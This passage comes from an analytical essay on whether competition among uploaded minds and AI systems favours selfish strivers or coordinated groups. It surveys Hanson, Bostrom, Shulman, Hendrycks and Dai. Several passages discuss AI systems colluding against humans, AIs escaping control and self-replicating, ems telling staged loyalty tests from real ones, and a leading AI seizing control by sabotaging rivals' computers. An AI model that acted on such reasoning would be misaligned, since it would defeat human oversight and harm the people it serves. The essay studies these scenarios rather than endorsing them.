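The strivers' initial rarity makes little difference. If they began with a millionth of all wealth instead of a thousandth, they would still match the leisure group's wealth after about 200 months. Keeping such people rare would therefore do little good, and Bostrom thinks we can safely assume that some people alive today would copy themselves freely and give up leisure if they could. The size of the strivers' growth advantage matters far more. If the leisure group managed 0.99 doublings a month, strivers who began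 with a thousandth of all wealth would take 83 years to catch up.

This kind of compounding would have little effect in Hanson's em era. Over two years of monthly doublings, the strivers' share would grow from 0.1 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. The rapid change in values that he predicts must come mainly from larger differences, such as one upload making a million copies and another making none.

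No economy could grow by a factor of 2^90, which is about 10^27. Once growth slows, the strivers can keep expanding only by claiming whatever is still unowned or by acquiring what the leisure group has. Bostrom compares the strivers to a fire consuming matter, space and sunlight that eudaemonic agents could have put to better use. His view that this would be a disaster even without theft depends on counting a good future that never happens as a loss. A reader who cares only about harm to particular people will find no such harm in the table.

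### Hendrycks and artificial selection

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks (2023) makes a related argument about AIs developed by companies and armies. He uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. Hendrycks thinks AIs will easily meet all three, because there will be many different systems, developers will base new versions on old ones, and customers will adopt some more than others.

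He then argues that selection will favour selfish systems, meaning ones that spread at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, while a rival tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI has more options and will sometimes make more money. Other companies copy it or lose business. In Bostrom's two scenarios, by contrast, competition can do damage even when everybody obeys the law.

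Hendrycks's argument requires rivalry among the companies and states that decide which AIs to build and copy. He says unprecedented global and economic coordination could prevent this rivalry and thwart selection, and he urges companies and nations to attempt it. The argument does not require the AIs themselves to be uncoordinated. He expects them to cooperate with one another, because they are more like each other than like humans and have more to gain from each other than from us. He also proposes that cooperating AIs could restrain a selfish one, but warns that such a group might collude against humans. Collusion among AIs would not protect humans from the results of selection, and might make them worse.

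In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied that Lewontin's conditions are too weak to support this conclusion. Dog breeding meets them too, and breeders have produced many meek and obedient dogs. Blind selection tends to produce selfish animals, but breeders choose which animals reproduce and can select against aggression. Boudry and Friederich regard AIs as domesticated because developers still control which ones are copied and released. They add that domesticated AIs can still be dangerous, since people also breed fighting dogs and an army might want lethal machines. They agree with Hendrycks that AIs that escaped human control and reproduced on their own would be a grave danger.

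In 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels objected to the comparison with animals. They argued that breeding cows for milk does not make them harder to control, but developers breed AIs for intelligence, and superior intelligence is what lets humans control other species. Boudry answers in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, also published in Quillette as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), that chess programs have far outstripped human players without becoming harder to control. This comparison is weak because, as he and Friederich point out in their own paper, a chess program has no conception of what it is or how it interacts with the world, and developers have strong incentives to build AIs that have one.

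Müller and his colleagues also point out that anyone can copy and alter an openly available model, so no single breeder is in charge. Boudry replies that thousands of medieval farmers bred crops without a central plan, and that this was still breeding. He does think self-copying AIs will probably escape at some point, by accident or through malice. Any imperfect attempt to eliminate them would favour those best at evading it, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, rather than the end of the world.

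The comparison with breeding is a good reply to Hendrycks, at least while humans decide which AIs to copy, but it does not rule out Bostrom's scenarios. Hanson's lenders are also breeders. They have foresight, decide which minds to copy, and have strong reasons to prefer honest and docile ones. If they also prefer workers who never want a day off, careful and lawful breeding will lead to the All-Work-And-No-Fun scenario.

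## Why did the authors assume no collusion?

Workers whom lenders have bred for honesty and diligence might still agree not to undercut one another. Hanson and Bostrom mostly assume that they won't, and their support for this is uneven. Hanson uses an analogy to argue that joint seizure is unlikely and gives a practical reason why common government is hard, but on wage cartels he offers little more than a definition. Bostrom assumes a lack of coordination in order to argue that people should coordinate.

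### Footnote 10

In footnote 10 of his 1994 article, Hanson says the "few" willing uploads who bring wages down must be numerous enough that they can't "effectively conspire to keep their wages high". He does not say how many that is, or why there would be that many. Strictly, he claims only that wages fall once there are too many willing uploads for a conspiracy to work, so if a dozen lawyers could together keep their wages high, a dozen would not count as "a few".

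Hanson's confidence probably comes from the example around the footnote. One lawyer who accepts lower pay can fill every vacancy with copies of herself, so a conspiracy would have to include everyone who can do the job and is willing to be copied. This is an inference, because Hanson never presents the example as an argument against cartels.

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson states the assumption openly, in the passage that Econlib reprinted, and promises to return to it in a section on whether there would be enough ems. His estimate of 1,000 scans and 1,000 tweaks comes from the same chapter. His defence therefore seems to be that, with so many possible entrants, somebody will always undercut the others.

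### Prices inside a family

Hanson does not extend the assumption to copies of the same person. In the 1994 article he compares training an upload to writing software, where the first copy is expensive and the rest are cheap. Like a software company, a family of copies has to charge more than the cost of running one more copy to recover its initial spending. If each copy could decide to make more, they would compete the price down until nobody could repay the loan that paid for the training. Hanson therefore suggests that some families would formally centralise decisions about how many copies to make, "to control prices", and that informal arrangements might be enough in other families.

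Hanson's premise rules out agreements between lineages but allows agreements within one. An economist would call an agreement within a lineage a cartel if the members were separate firms.

He later described the mechanism more precisely in the comments under his post *Boost For Being Best* on the blog Overcoming Bias. He wrote that a clan pays for its members' training and marketing in return for a fraction of their wages. A member may make a copy to fill a new job only if the copy will pay that fraction too. The copy therefore cannot agree to work for bare subsistence, so the contract sets a minimum wage.

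A commenter objected that no contract enforces itself. Whenever computing time comes free, it will go at auction to the em who can pay most, and many ems would give up everything they earn rather than stop existing. A copy who must either stop existing or undercut the clan's price loses nothing by undercutting it. One such copy is enough, because she can then supply the whole market at the lower wage. The commenter also doubted that a clan could keep a clever mind from escaping with outside help.

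Hanson replied that clans without such contracts would fail to cover their fixed costs and go bankrupt, leaving only the clans that had them. This explains why a clan would want the contract but not how it would catch a copy who broke it, and selection can favour clans that enforce their contracts only if some clans find a way to do so.

Recovering training costs also justifies only a small mark-up in a large trade. For the accountant with 10,000 copies, training added a fifth of a cent to an hourly cost of $1, so her clan needs a price floor of $1.002. But a clan that can enforce that floor can presumably also enforce one of $3, as long as no rival clan undercuts it.

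### When a cartel of rivals can last

Economists have a standard condition for when such rivals could keep the price high together. Suppose N sellers have equal costs, and each could serve the whole market alone. If they all keep the price high, they earn a total profit of Π per period, or Π/N each. A seller who charges slightly less takes almost all of Π for one period. The others then cut their prices to cost, and nobody makes a profit after that.

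Let δ be the discount factor, which is the value today of a dollar due one period from now. Keeping to the agreement for ever is worth

Π/N × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = Π / (N(1 − δ))

and cheating is worth Π. Collusion therefore lasts only if the first amount is at least as large as the second, which means

δ ≥ 1 − 1/N

To sustain a cartel, two sellers need a discount factor of at least 0.5, and 1,000 sellers need at least 0.999. In a large group, each member's share of the cartel profit is so small that taking the whole market for one period is worth more than sharing it for a long time.

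The textbook case of price competition assumes that one seller could serve everybody. That is usually false of human workers, but it is true of Hanson's contract lawyer, who can fill every job with copies. Copying therefore makes the textbook case realistic for labour, and cheating on a wage agreement much more tempting for an upload than for a member of a human union.

The length of a "period", the time a cheat has before the others notice and respond, matters as much as the number of sellers. In *Tacit Collusion under Interest Rate Fluctuations*, Dal Bó (2002) finds that the prices firms can sustain depend on both the level of the discount factor, which changes with the interest rate, and how much it fluctuates. Interest rates would be extremely high in Hanson's em economy. If wealth doubles every 30 days and investors can earn that return, a dollar due in 30 days is worth 50 cents now.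 The table shows how quickly sellers would have to respond for a cartel to survive at that rate.

| Number of sellers | Lowest discount factor | Longest time to respond, if wealth doubles every 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 30 days |
| 10 | 0.9 | 4.6 days |
| 100 | 0.99 | 10 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 62 minutes |

Hanson's typical em runs at a thousand times human speed, so 62 minutes would feel like about six weeks to her. If wages were public, a thousand ems could easily notice a price cut and respond to it in that time. High interest rates alone therefore don't rule out large cartels. Secrecy is a bigger obstacle, because an undetected cheat has no reason to stop.

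Meeting the condition also doesn't mean that a cartel will form. Patient sellers could just as well keep competing, and some of them would have to settle on the higher price. They might do so without conspiring in Hanson's sense. In *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2007) describe how a few large sellers can raise prices together without any explicit agreement. In the 2003 version, written for the European Commission, they put the number of competitors first among the factors that bear on collusion.

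### Entry, and how many sellers there really are

The condition treats N as fixed, but in Hanson's scenario anyone with a suitable mind and a loan can enter the trade. A newcomer has no share of the cartel profit to lose, so the threat of a price war doesn't deter her as it does a member. If the cartel starts a price war to keep her out, its members lose their own profits too. If it lets her in, each member's share shrinks and another newcomer soon follows.

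Suppose a cartel of accountants expects $20 million of profit over the life of the trade, and scanning and training a new accountant costs $1 million. If the cartel admits everyone who asks, sellers keep joining until there are 20 and each one's share of the profit only just covers that cost. The price can still be high, but no accountant is better off for it. The lowest discount factor at which the agreement holds also rises, from 0.5 with two sellers to 0.95 with 20.

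Entry could be cheaper still. Hanson told io9 that some ems would offer themselves as "open source", free for anyone to copy and ready to do any task. An employer facing a cartel could download one. The cartel could then charge only for what its own members did better, plus the cost of training the open-source em in the trade. Free entry, rather than the large number of workers, is the best reason to think Hanson was right about cartels in ordinary trades.

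The number of workers can overstate the number of sellers, because a copy who cannot set her own price is not a separate seller. Hanson expects each clan to negotiate over labour as a unit. If all thousand copies of the accountant must follow their clan's price, they count as one seller. If one other clan can do the same work, N is two, and the lowest discount factor that sustains collusion falls from 0.999 to 0.5. The 1,000 clans that earn most of the wages in *The Age of Em* are spread over every trade in the economy, so a particular trade might have only two or three serious competitors.

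This creates a tension in Hanson's own wage formula, which includes whatever extra pay it takes to get two productive ems to compete for a type of job. He treats two competitors as enough to bring the wage down, but when the same sellers meet repeatedly, collusion is easiest if there are only two of them.

Hanson partly allows for this. In *Boost For Being Best* he works out what happens if the two best clans in a trade coordinate completely on wages while the third competes with them as hard as it can. The agreement raises the extra leisure the best clan can take from 20 minutes a day to 30, and the second-best clan's from none to 10, because together they can charge for the second clan's advantage over the third. By the same arithmetic, adding the third clan would give each clan in the agreement only about seven minutes more, since the third clan's advantage over the fourth is smaller.

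Collusion among the leading clans in a trade would therefore leave them slightly better off, as long as the next-best clan stays outside the agreement. The Bayesian Investor review of Hanson's book fairly summarises his view that ems can restrain wage competition somewhat, but less than they want. Wages could rise far above subsistence only if the agreement included every clan good enough to do the job and kept new ones out. That is unlikely in accountancy, but it might be possible in a trade that requires a very rare mind or many years of costly training.

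### The short and the tall

A joint seizure has to succeed only once, so the arguments from entry and undercutting don't apply to it, and Hanson treated it separately in 1994. He imagined uploads refusing to repay their loans and grabbing other people's capital. He compared this with our children refusing to repay their student loans or pay for the pensions of the old, and with the short people revolting tonight and killing all the tall people.

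Many groups could take over a society by force if they coordinated, but they rarely do. Hanson gives two reasons, using short people as an example. Short people know that if they kill the tall tonight, the blond might be next, and nobody can tell where the killing would end. They are also mixed in with everybody else, and some of their best friends are tall. Hanson contrasts these groups with ones that do fight, such as neighbouring nations, ethnic minorities under another group's rule, and slaves.

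He concludes that the best way to keep the peace is to let uploads live and work among ordinary people, and borrow and trade through the same institutions. He thinks it would be dangerous to banish them to space or the sea, tax them especially heavily, or treat them as property. He expects uploads to be peaceful if humans integrate them, so readers who expect humans to treat uploads as software can't rely on his prediction.

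The analogy also depends on features of short people that copies lack. A short man doesn't know which other short men would join a massacre, and he would have to ask many strangers to find out. A copy can start by asking herself whether she would join. Short people also have no leader, while Hanson notes elsewhere that large copy families could easily find someone to represent them in a legislature. Both differences make it easier for copies to act together. But he also expects a member of a million-copy family to try hard to be different from the rest, including in her values, so her guesses about the others would become less accurate over time.

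The fear of being the next victim deters collusion better between clans than within one, because copies of one accountant have no obvious difference over which to turn on each other. But if the accountants seize their clients' money, the lawyers' clan sees that it could be robbed too and has a reason to stop them. In a world of a thousand powerful clans, this could be a strong deterrent. It would be weaker if the victims were all human. People who kill others over an arbitrary difference, such as height, may well choose another difference next. The difference between ems and humans is not arbitrary in that way, so ems might rob humans without each clan concluding that it would be next.

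Hanson's later book, *The Age of Em*, undermines the argument from integration most. Humans in the book live comfortably on the margins of em society. The typical em runs a thousand times faster than a human, so a ten-minute chat with a human would last about a week for the em. Whole work teams are copied together, and in the larger labour markets they mostly socialise among themselves, so few of these ems would have a human best friend. Hanson came to rely more heavily on the rest of the argument, that humans and ems share an interest in the same courts and property rules.

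The book also contains a better reason to doubt that copies could plan a seizure, although Hanson does not present it as one. He expects ems to agree to occasional spells in simulations that they cannot tell from reality. An em in a very unusual situation, such as being invited to steal everything on an agreed night, will suspect a test and behave especially loyally. Copying also makes such tests easier to run, since an employer can give copies of the same em a thousand different invitations and see which ones they accept. This deterrent would fail if the conspirators controlled the tests or found a reliable way to tell real invitations from staged ones.

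The economist Bryan Caplan suggested another reason in a post on Econlib (2016). Humans will at first decide which brains to copy and what circumstances the copies wake up in, and he expects self-interest to guide these choices unless morality or law prevents it. Owners can select workers with docile personalities, who would not revolt. Owners can also run a few dozen copies under life-or-death incentives to find out what a mind can do, and then hold every later copy to that standard.

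Caplan offers this as a reason to expect slavery, which is one of the conditions Hanson associates with revolt. Hanson answers in his book that low em wages would leave little profit in owning slaves. If Caplan is right, avoiding a seizure would depend entirely on how well the owners had judged character. A docile workforce is also safe only while the people giving it orders are safe, because docile copies might follow the leader of their own clan as readily as an owner.

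### Why not cap the number of copies?

Hanson considered a cap on copying from the start. In 1994 he expected competition from "machine-people" to alarm voters, and thought they might restrict or forbid copying. Without a world government or strong agreements among countries, he wrote, somebody would develop uploads elsewhere and a ban would only delay the transition. Even a world government might miss copying that people hid with cryptography.

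Hanson made this argument most fully in *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes, 2007), with the sociologist James Hughes, who had criticised the 1994 article in his book *Citizen Cyborg*. They argue over a case in which running an upload costs $1 a year but the legal minimum wage is $100 a year. John Smith wants to start a business that needs 10,000 workers. Hiring them legally would cost him $1,000,000 a year, while secretly running 10,000 copies of himself would cost $10,000 plus the cost of hiding the computers. The copies are unlikely to complain, because they are all John Smith.

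To stop him, Hanson says, inspectors might have to examine every computer that could run an upload efficiently, or estimate how many workers each product requires and investigate firms that seemed to have too few. The further the legal wage rises above the cost of an upload, the more profitable cheating becomes and the harsher enforcement must be. Hanson finds it hard to imagine regulation raising wages to more than ten times their unregulated level.

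Hidden copies would also undermine a private cartel. Smith's workers never appear on the labour market, so the other sellers see no price cut to respond to, and an hour's warning would not help them.

Enforcement would also have to be worldwide, or businesses would move to what Hanson calls "free wage zones". He told io9 that the em economy would flourish in the few places that welcomed it, and that those places would soon dominate. Fast growth makes this a serious problem. If one city had 1 per cent of the world economy and doubled its output every month while everywhere else stood still, it would overtake the rest of the world combined in less than seven months.

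This is the reasoning behind Hanson's brief remark in *The Age of Em* that the surveillance needed for a worldwide limit on copying is "hard to manage". Hughes disputed how much this difficulty would matter. He pointed out that he broke the speed limit every day on his way to work and had received two tickets in ten years. Catching everyone with patrol cars would be unaffordable, but putting a tracker in each car would make it cheap. He expected the cost of watching for illegal copies to fall similarly, leaving voters to decide how much surveillance they would accept.

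Hanson's own book supports Hughes here. It describes police spurs who could search private files, report only the crimes they found, and then end, so that nothing else they had seen would be revealed. They could check John Smith's computers without exposing his secrets, which would remove much of the privacy objection to surveillance. But a city that profited from illegal copies could still refuse to let them in, and Hanson and Hughes both think that controlling copying would require global governance. The serious obstacle is therefore getting every government to take part, and surveillance is a smaller one than Hanson's summary suggests.

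### Hanson's baseline

Hughes suspected instead that Hanson, whom he took for a libertarian, had left out unions, minimum wages and laws on working hours because he disliked them. Hughes wanted collective bargaining laws that would reserve at least 30 per cent of an upload's computing time for its own enrichment. Hanson denied being a libertarian and said that Hughes had mistaken his silence for hostility. He had thought a little about how to regulate uploads, but he found the situation messy and felt uncertain, so he decided to say nothing.

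Hanson's stated reason was about method. He says that an economic theorist begins with the simplest model that captures the essence of a situation, then changes it to study outside influences and possible policies. The simplest model usually has little regulation. In his closing remarks he adds that actual regulation is usually light. This claim about the world is much more open to dispute than the claim about simplicity.

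Assuming no collusion greatly simplifies the analysis. Supply and demand give a definite wage when each worker takes the going rate as given and decides whether to work, or be copied, at that rate. The economist needs to know only what an em costs and how much one more would add to output. If sellers can collude, the wage also depends on who belongs to the agreement, how patient they are, how quickly they detect cheating and what each expects the others to do. Two sellers with a discount factor of 0.6 could sustain the lowest price, the highest that employers would pay, or anything in between. Hanson could not have derived hundreds of pages of detail from such a wide range of possible wages.

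A baseline is useful only if the author goes on to vary it. The chapter summaries of *The Age of Em* list alternatives to the main scenario, including laws that restrict copying, clans that fragment and stronger global governance, but Hanson discusses them only briefly. His detailed predictions about wages, working hours and spurs all assume competition. In a passage that Econlib quotes, he defends this approach by saying that he looks first for what is likely to happen if nobody makes a special effort to avoid it. This is a sensible way to treat government, which requires special effort, but it is less convincing for cartels, since sellers who gain from keeping prices high may do so without anyone organising them.

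### Bostrom's conditional

In his 2004 essay, Bostrom examines what would be lost if agents failed to coordinate. He makes no forecast, so he does not need to show that they would fail.

Bostrom argues that keeping single-minded strivers out of the population won't work, because some already exist. Society would therefore have to change the rules so that people who live worthwhile lives can compete with them, perhaps by taxing the outsourcing of mental functions. But a single country that did this would grow more slowly than its rivals, and selection would then operate between countries instead of between individuals. The country's leaders might even abandon the policy before any rival overtook it, because they could foresee that happening. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could keep the policy going, because only a singleton has no rivals.

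Bostrom never mentions wage cartels, but the same reasoning rules them out. Like the single country, a cartel that won its members shorter hours would shrink relative to anyone who stayed outside it. Bostrom cites Hanson's 1994 article for the economics of uploading, so he inherits footnote 10, but his argument doesn't depend on it much.

He does give one reason why agents who want a better outcome might fail to produce it. Suppose a million people would all like conscious, playful beings to exist in the distant future. Each sees that her own contribution would make almost no difference, so each spends her money on something else, and such beings disappear, even though they would all have preferred that everyone pay into a common fund. This free-rider problem also makes it harder for workers to hold up a wage.

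Bostrom thinks the problem could be solved. He sees a long historical trend towards political integration, expects better surveillance and lie detection to advance it, and discusses alliances whose members could bind themselves permanently. If digital minds turned out to be good at coordinating, Hanson's wage forecast would be in doubt, but Bostrom would have one of the things he wanted. Whether coordination helped would depend on who was in the coalition, because a permanent alliance of agents who cared only about growth would leave no more room for eudaemonic agents than competition did.

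## Would competition itself produce coordination?

Competition rewards whatever is productive, and groups whose members act together often produce more than individuals who don't. The pressure that drives wages down should therefore also produce such groups. This objection is more serious than any doubt about footnote 10, because it leads to a different conclusion even if everything Hanson and Bostrom assume about copying and selection is true. Shulman made the objection about emulations in 2010, and Hanson later answered him directly.

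### Workers who accept deletion

An emulation's productivity varies as she tires, gets distracted or grows bored, and she produces nothing while asleep. Shulman points out that her operators could save her state regularly, find the moment when she worked best, and start a copy from that moment whenever a short task comes up. When the copy finishes, they delete it and give the hardware to a fresh one. If a job takes longer than the peak lasts, a copy can first read up on it. The operators then save that copy's state and divide the work among new copies made from it.

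Suppose an accountant checks four accounts an hour at her best and two on average, and works eight hours in every 24. An ordinary emulation of her would check 16 accounts per day of computer time, while copies who always start from her peak would check 96. Shulman says only that the gain might be severalfold for tasks that take less than an hour. Using copies this way requires deleting enormous numbers of them, and a copy who cared mainly about her own survival would rather escape.

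Operators can make this gain only once, but Shulman thinks experiments in training could bring larger, cumulative gains. Trainers could teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, test them all, and start the next round from the best. They could also alter the emulation software to imitate the effects of drugs, surgery or genetic changes. Most alterations would leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, but a few might help. If a lineage accepts deletion, the failures' hardware can be used for new trials instead of supporting every failed copy. Some discoveries would work only on the mind that produced them, so rivals would gain nothing by stealing them.

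Employers could use similar methods to find workers they can trust. They could interview copies of a saved emulation, put them through staged situations, and watch the software directly until they knew the emulation's loyalties. Every later copy of that saved state would start with the same loyalties. Hanson expects members of a large copy family to grow apart, but members of a superorganism would accept deletion before they diverged.

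Shulman doesn't think this requires a new kind of person. In a survey he cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives a teletransporter, which destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought that she dies. The survey is weak evidence because its question was about a successor who continues one's own life, not about dying so that a sibling copy can carry on. But a few volunteers would be enough, since each could be copied many times, and some people already give their lives for a country or a cause. Even a selfish founder has a reason to create unselfish descendants. If she cares equally about two future copies of herself, she will want each to care about the other as much as about itself.

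### Profits without courts

Hanson's account of clan contracts does not explain how a clan would stop a desperate copy from undercutting its minimum wage. Shulman's superorganism would also solve this problem, because its copies would rather stop existing than harm their clan and so would not undercut the wage.

Shulman expects restraint in copying to be valuable wherever a lineage has spent heavily on experiments, because unlimited copying would keep it from recovering the cost. Patents and copyrights might help, but labour would be a much larger share of business costs than any software is today, so the temptation to pirate a good worker would be unprecedented. Copies with stable shared values could limit their own numbers without going to court, keep the monopoly profit and pay for more experiments. Their restraint would not, however, protect the lineage from outsiders who steal a copy.

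Superorganisms would be tougher rivals for independent emulations than other emulations are. Suppose an hour of computer time costs $1 and an ordinary emulation produces $1 worth of work in it. A superorganism that produces $1.50 worth of work in the same hour can bid up to $1.50 for the hardware, pricing out the ordinary emulation. Shulman concludes that superorganisms could come to make up most of the emulation population in an unregulated market, in which case competition would have produced a great deal of coordination.

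### The war that kills nine tenths

Shulman extends the argument to two countries with weapons of mass destruction. Either could destroy the other in a surprise attack, but the retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's own inhabitants. If those inhabitants care about their own survival, attacking would be a disaster, since each would face a 90 per cent chance of death. Shulman argues that for a superorganism, the deaths would be no worse than the deletions of an ordinary working day, and it could replace the dead as it built new hardware with the spoils of war. A population that lost 90 per cent of its members would need about 3.3 doublings to recover, which would take about 100 days at one doubling a month.

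Part of this advantage comes from being digital rather than from being united. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom observes that the threat of a retaliatory strike killing nine tenths of a digital population would hardly deter an attack if the dead had backups. This would also apply to self-interested emulations if they regarded being restored from a backup as survival. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects ems to fear war because of the destruction it causes, even though they need not fear death.

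Shulman's comparison also includes only two powers. If there were ten of equal strength and one attacked another, the attacker would keep a tenth of its strength and face eight undamaged rivals. Those rivals would be growing too, so the attacker would stay behind them unless the spoils were very large. An attack that completely destroys its victim may leave little to take except land and access to energy. So although willingness to die gives a superorganism a clear advantage against a single rival, it may give it none when there are many watchful powers.

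### One mind running the economy

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that members of a superorganism need not be copies of one person, as long as they are all fully committed to the same goal. Anyone who could reliably give digital workers a chosen goal could build a superorganism. He also argues that copies of one person need not have too narrow a range of skills. If the original person had many talents, one copy could train as an accountant and another as an electrical engineer, though their underlying talents would remain the same.

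Bostrom adds that the advantage depends partly on the law. If the law forbids deleting emulations without their consent, a firm whose workers want to live must pay for their upkeep long after it stops needing them, a cost that a firm of volunteers avoids. Where the law allows involuntary deletion, the volunteers' main remaining advantage is that they need less supervision and waste less effort on office politics. Banning involuntary deletion would therefore strengthen selection for emulations who do not want that protection.

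In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Wei Dai (2019) applies similar reasoning to artificial general intelligence. Large firms have an advantage in many industries because they can spread fixed costs over more sales. Firms stop growing because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number. Employees have their own aims, so managers must monitor them, and departments hide information from one another. If every worker were an AI that shared the chief executive's aims, almost all of these costs would disappear. Dai sees no efficiency reason against having copies of one AI run the whole economy. A country might even put all its productive resources under one AI to outcompete other countries.

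One of Dai's examples is a merger between monopolies in different industries. Suppose one company makes a chip for $2, and another builds it into a robot at no further cost. At a price of P dollars, customers buy 10 − P robots. If the companies are separate, each adds its own mark-up. The chip maker earns most by charging $6, the robot maker then charges $8, and they sell two robots for a combined profit of $12. If they merge, the chip passes between departments at its cost of $2. The merged company charges $6, sells four robots and makes $16, so both customers and owners gain.

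### Hanson's reply to Shulman

The two companies could get the same $16 without merging if the chip maker sold chips at $2 each and charged the robot maker a fixed fee. Any fee between $8 and $12 would leave neither company worse off than before. They would only have to agree on the fee and keep the agreement.

Hanson's main reply, in the blog post *Shulman On Superorgs*, is that ordinary arrangements can capture most of the gains that Shulman attributes to shared values. For example, before an em makes a copy, she can agree that it will start with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay to live. Farmers have long lived on similar terms, since they starved if their land did not produce enough. Ems would need property rights anyway to stop other clans from robbing or enslaving them, and extending those rights to dealings within a clan would add little cost.

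This reply works well for peak-state copies. Ordinary ems in Hanson's book already make spurs, and think of a spur's end as choosing not to remember part of their lives. This requires a relaxed view of endings, but not devotion to a clan. The reply works less well for restraint in copying, because contracts depend on enforcement and a court can take nothing from a copy who is about to end.

Hanson also argues that unity has drawbacks. If a superorganism deletes every copy after a short job and restarts from the same saved mind, it loses what the copies learned. One copy may have become a better tax accountant and another a better auditor, and there may be no easy way to merge these skills into one mind. The mind that does best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist. But if copies specialise for years, their values may drift along with their skills, and finding and correcting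 the drift could take a lot of work. Hanson adds that evolution has already adapted human minds to work in loyal teams, so making them more loyal would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility.

Saved states make drift more manageable than Hanson suggests. Suppose a superorganism has a million workers in a thousand specialities. It could save one trained specialist of each kind, test her loyalties thoroughly, and staff the whole speciality with short-lived copies of her. It would then need to test a thousand minds instead of a million. It would have to repeat the tests whenever it updated a specialist's training, so the amount of testing would depend on how quickly knowledge went out of date.

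Hanson's point about scale is harder to answer. Organisms, teams and firms often get their parts to share values, but species, nations and the world as a whole achieve this much less, even though war makes unity very valuable to nations. Hanson concludes that Shulman has shown at most that em organisations would be somewhat larger than ours. He accepts that ems copied from the same highly trained worker would coordinate a little better, but sees no reason for this to spread to the whole of civilisation.

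### What happened to human clans

Hanson also cites historical evidence that competition can work against close-knit groups. In the post *Beware Extended Family*, he summarises research on clans, the extended families that organised production, marriage, war, law and insurance in most farming societies. People trusted their relatives and felt little obligation to treat outsiders fairly. Industry needed people who would move to a new town, change jobs and deal honestly with strangers. Northern Europe, where clans weakened early, developed bigger and stronger firms, cities and nations, and is richer today.

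According to one paper that Hanson quotes, countries with stronger family ties have lower incomes and worse institutions on average, but people with strong family ties report being happier and healthier. Successful economies therefore seem to have given up a kind of cooperation that was good for its members. Hanson expects em economies to do the same. Copies of one person have even stronger reasons to help each other than cousins do, so a manager might fill every vacancy with her own copies, even when another clan would suit the job better. Firms and cities that wanted flexible, specialised workforces would guard against this and avoid depending on any one clan.

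The evidence is mostly correlational, and some of it conflicts. Among the studies Hanson quotes, one found that share prices in Canadian family firms fell by 3.2 per cent over the three days around the appointment of a family successor. Another found that firms controlled by their founding families were worth more and ran more efficiently. *The Costs and Benefits of Clan Culture*, a study of China in the 1950s, found that strong clans helped communities in one episode and harmed them in another, depending on the wider institutions. Superorganisms might also avoid some of the problems of family firms. A family business may have to choose between a capable outsider and a mediocre relative, but a clan that wins most of the jobs in a trade presumably wins them because its members are very good at the work.

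Even if Hanson is right about clans, the firms, cities and nations that took over from them could each organise far more people. Hanson extrapolates from earlier eras to groups of about a trillion in the em era, and expects most ems to live in a few big city-states. His evidence suggests that competition favours large groups of unrelated people held together by law and contract. That is a good reply to the claim that copy families will run everything, but it does not rule out coordination on a very large scale.

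### Clan politics among ems

*The Age of Em* accepts more of Shulman's picture than Hanson's blog post might suggest. In the book, ems trust their clans more than we trust our families or identical twins. Clans bargain over wages, buy goods together, share legal liability, and discourage their members from arguing or competing with one another. Hanson expects selection to favour personalities that are good at governing copies of themselves, which is close to Shulman's claim that competition produces unity within a lineage.

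Hanson also expects nepotism to be a bigger problem than it is in human families, so ems would need strong policies to suppress it. For example, it would damage trust in professional experts, because an expert might slant her advice to help her clan. Shifting coalitions of clans may dominate the politics of em firms and cities, which would then spend heavily on lobbying and on adapting to each change of control. Hanson says ems may try many policies to limit these coalitions.

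A coalition that dominates a city's politics can write or weaken the city's rules on nepotism. Competition between cities could limit this. A city that gave good jobs to one clan's mediocre members would lose business to a better-run city, and clans left out of the coalition would have a reason to move. But this check works only while there are several independent cities, and it doesn't explain why they would stay independent.

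Hanson also thinks central rulers would be more effective than they are today. A ruler could run faster than her subjects and put her own short-lived copies in positions of trust. Shulman describes the extreme case, in which a state fills its army, police and bureaucracy with copies of one carefully tested emulation and replaces them before their views can change. There could be as many of these officials as there are other residents. He notes that a state could use this power to enforce a liberal constitution or to create a permanent totalitarian regime.

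### From a few blocs to one

Selection among groups requires rival groups. It can explain why a loyal clan displaces a quarrelsome one, or why a well-organised city grows faster than its neighbours, but it cannot favour an agreement that includes everyone in the same way, because no rivals would be left outside it. Internally united clans, firms or countries could therefore remain rivals indefinitely. To end the rivalry, one group would have to outgrow the others, conquer them or make a deal with them.

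The route Dai's argument suggests, outgrowing the other blocs, could be slow. Suppose one bloc has a tenth of the world economy and doubles 1.1 times a month while the rest of the world doubles once. It would take about 32 months to reach half of the world economy, which is longer than Hanson expects the em era to last. A much larger growth advantage would shorten this time but also give the other blocs a strong reason to copy the leader's methods or unite against it.

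Whether a leading AI could conquer its rivals depends less on the size of its lead than on how fast it is improving. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), an essay on whether one AI or many will end up in control, argues that the leader's capability must double in much less time than its rivals need to catch up. An AI with a one-month lead is only 26 per cent ahead if its capability doubles every three months, but about a billion times ahead if it doubles every day. The essay leans weakly against the faster case, because training a successor usually takes three to six months and obtaining more chips and power takes months or years. The leader would also have to turn its advantage into control before the others caught up, perhaps by sabotaging their computers.

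Emulations might get a second chance at conquest if, as Bostrom supposes in *Superintelligence*, emulated researchers eventually invent a much more capable kind of artificial intelligence. These researchers could be working thousands of times faster than humans, so a country a few days ahead might finish the new technology before anyone else. The lead would give it little advantage if spying had sped up as much as research. A single power with a large enough technical lead could win even if competition had not made it more united and its citizens disliked one another.

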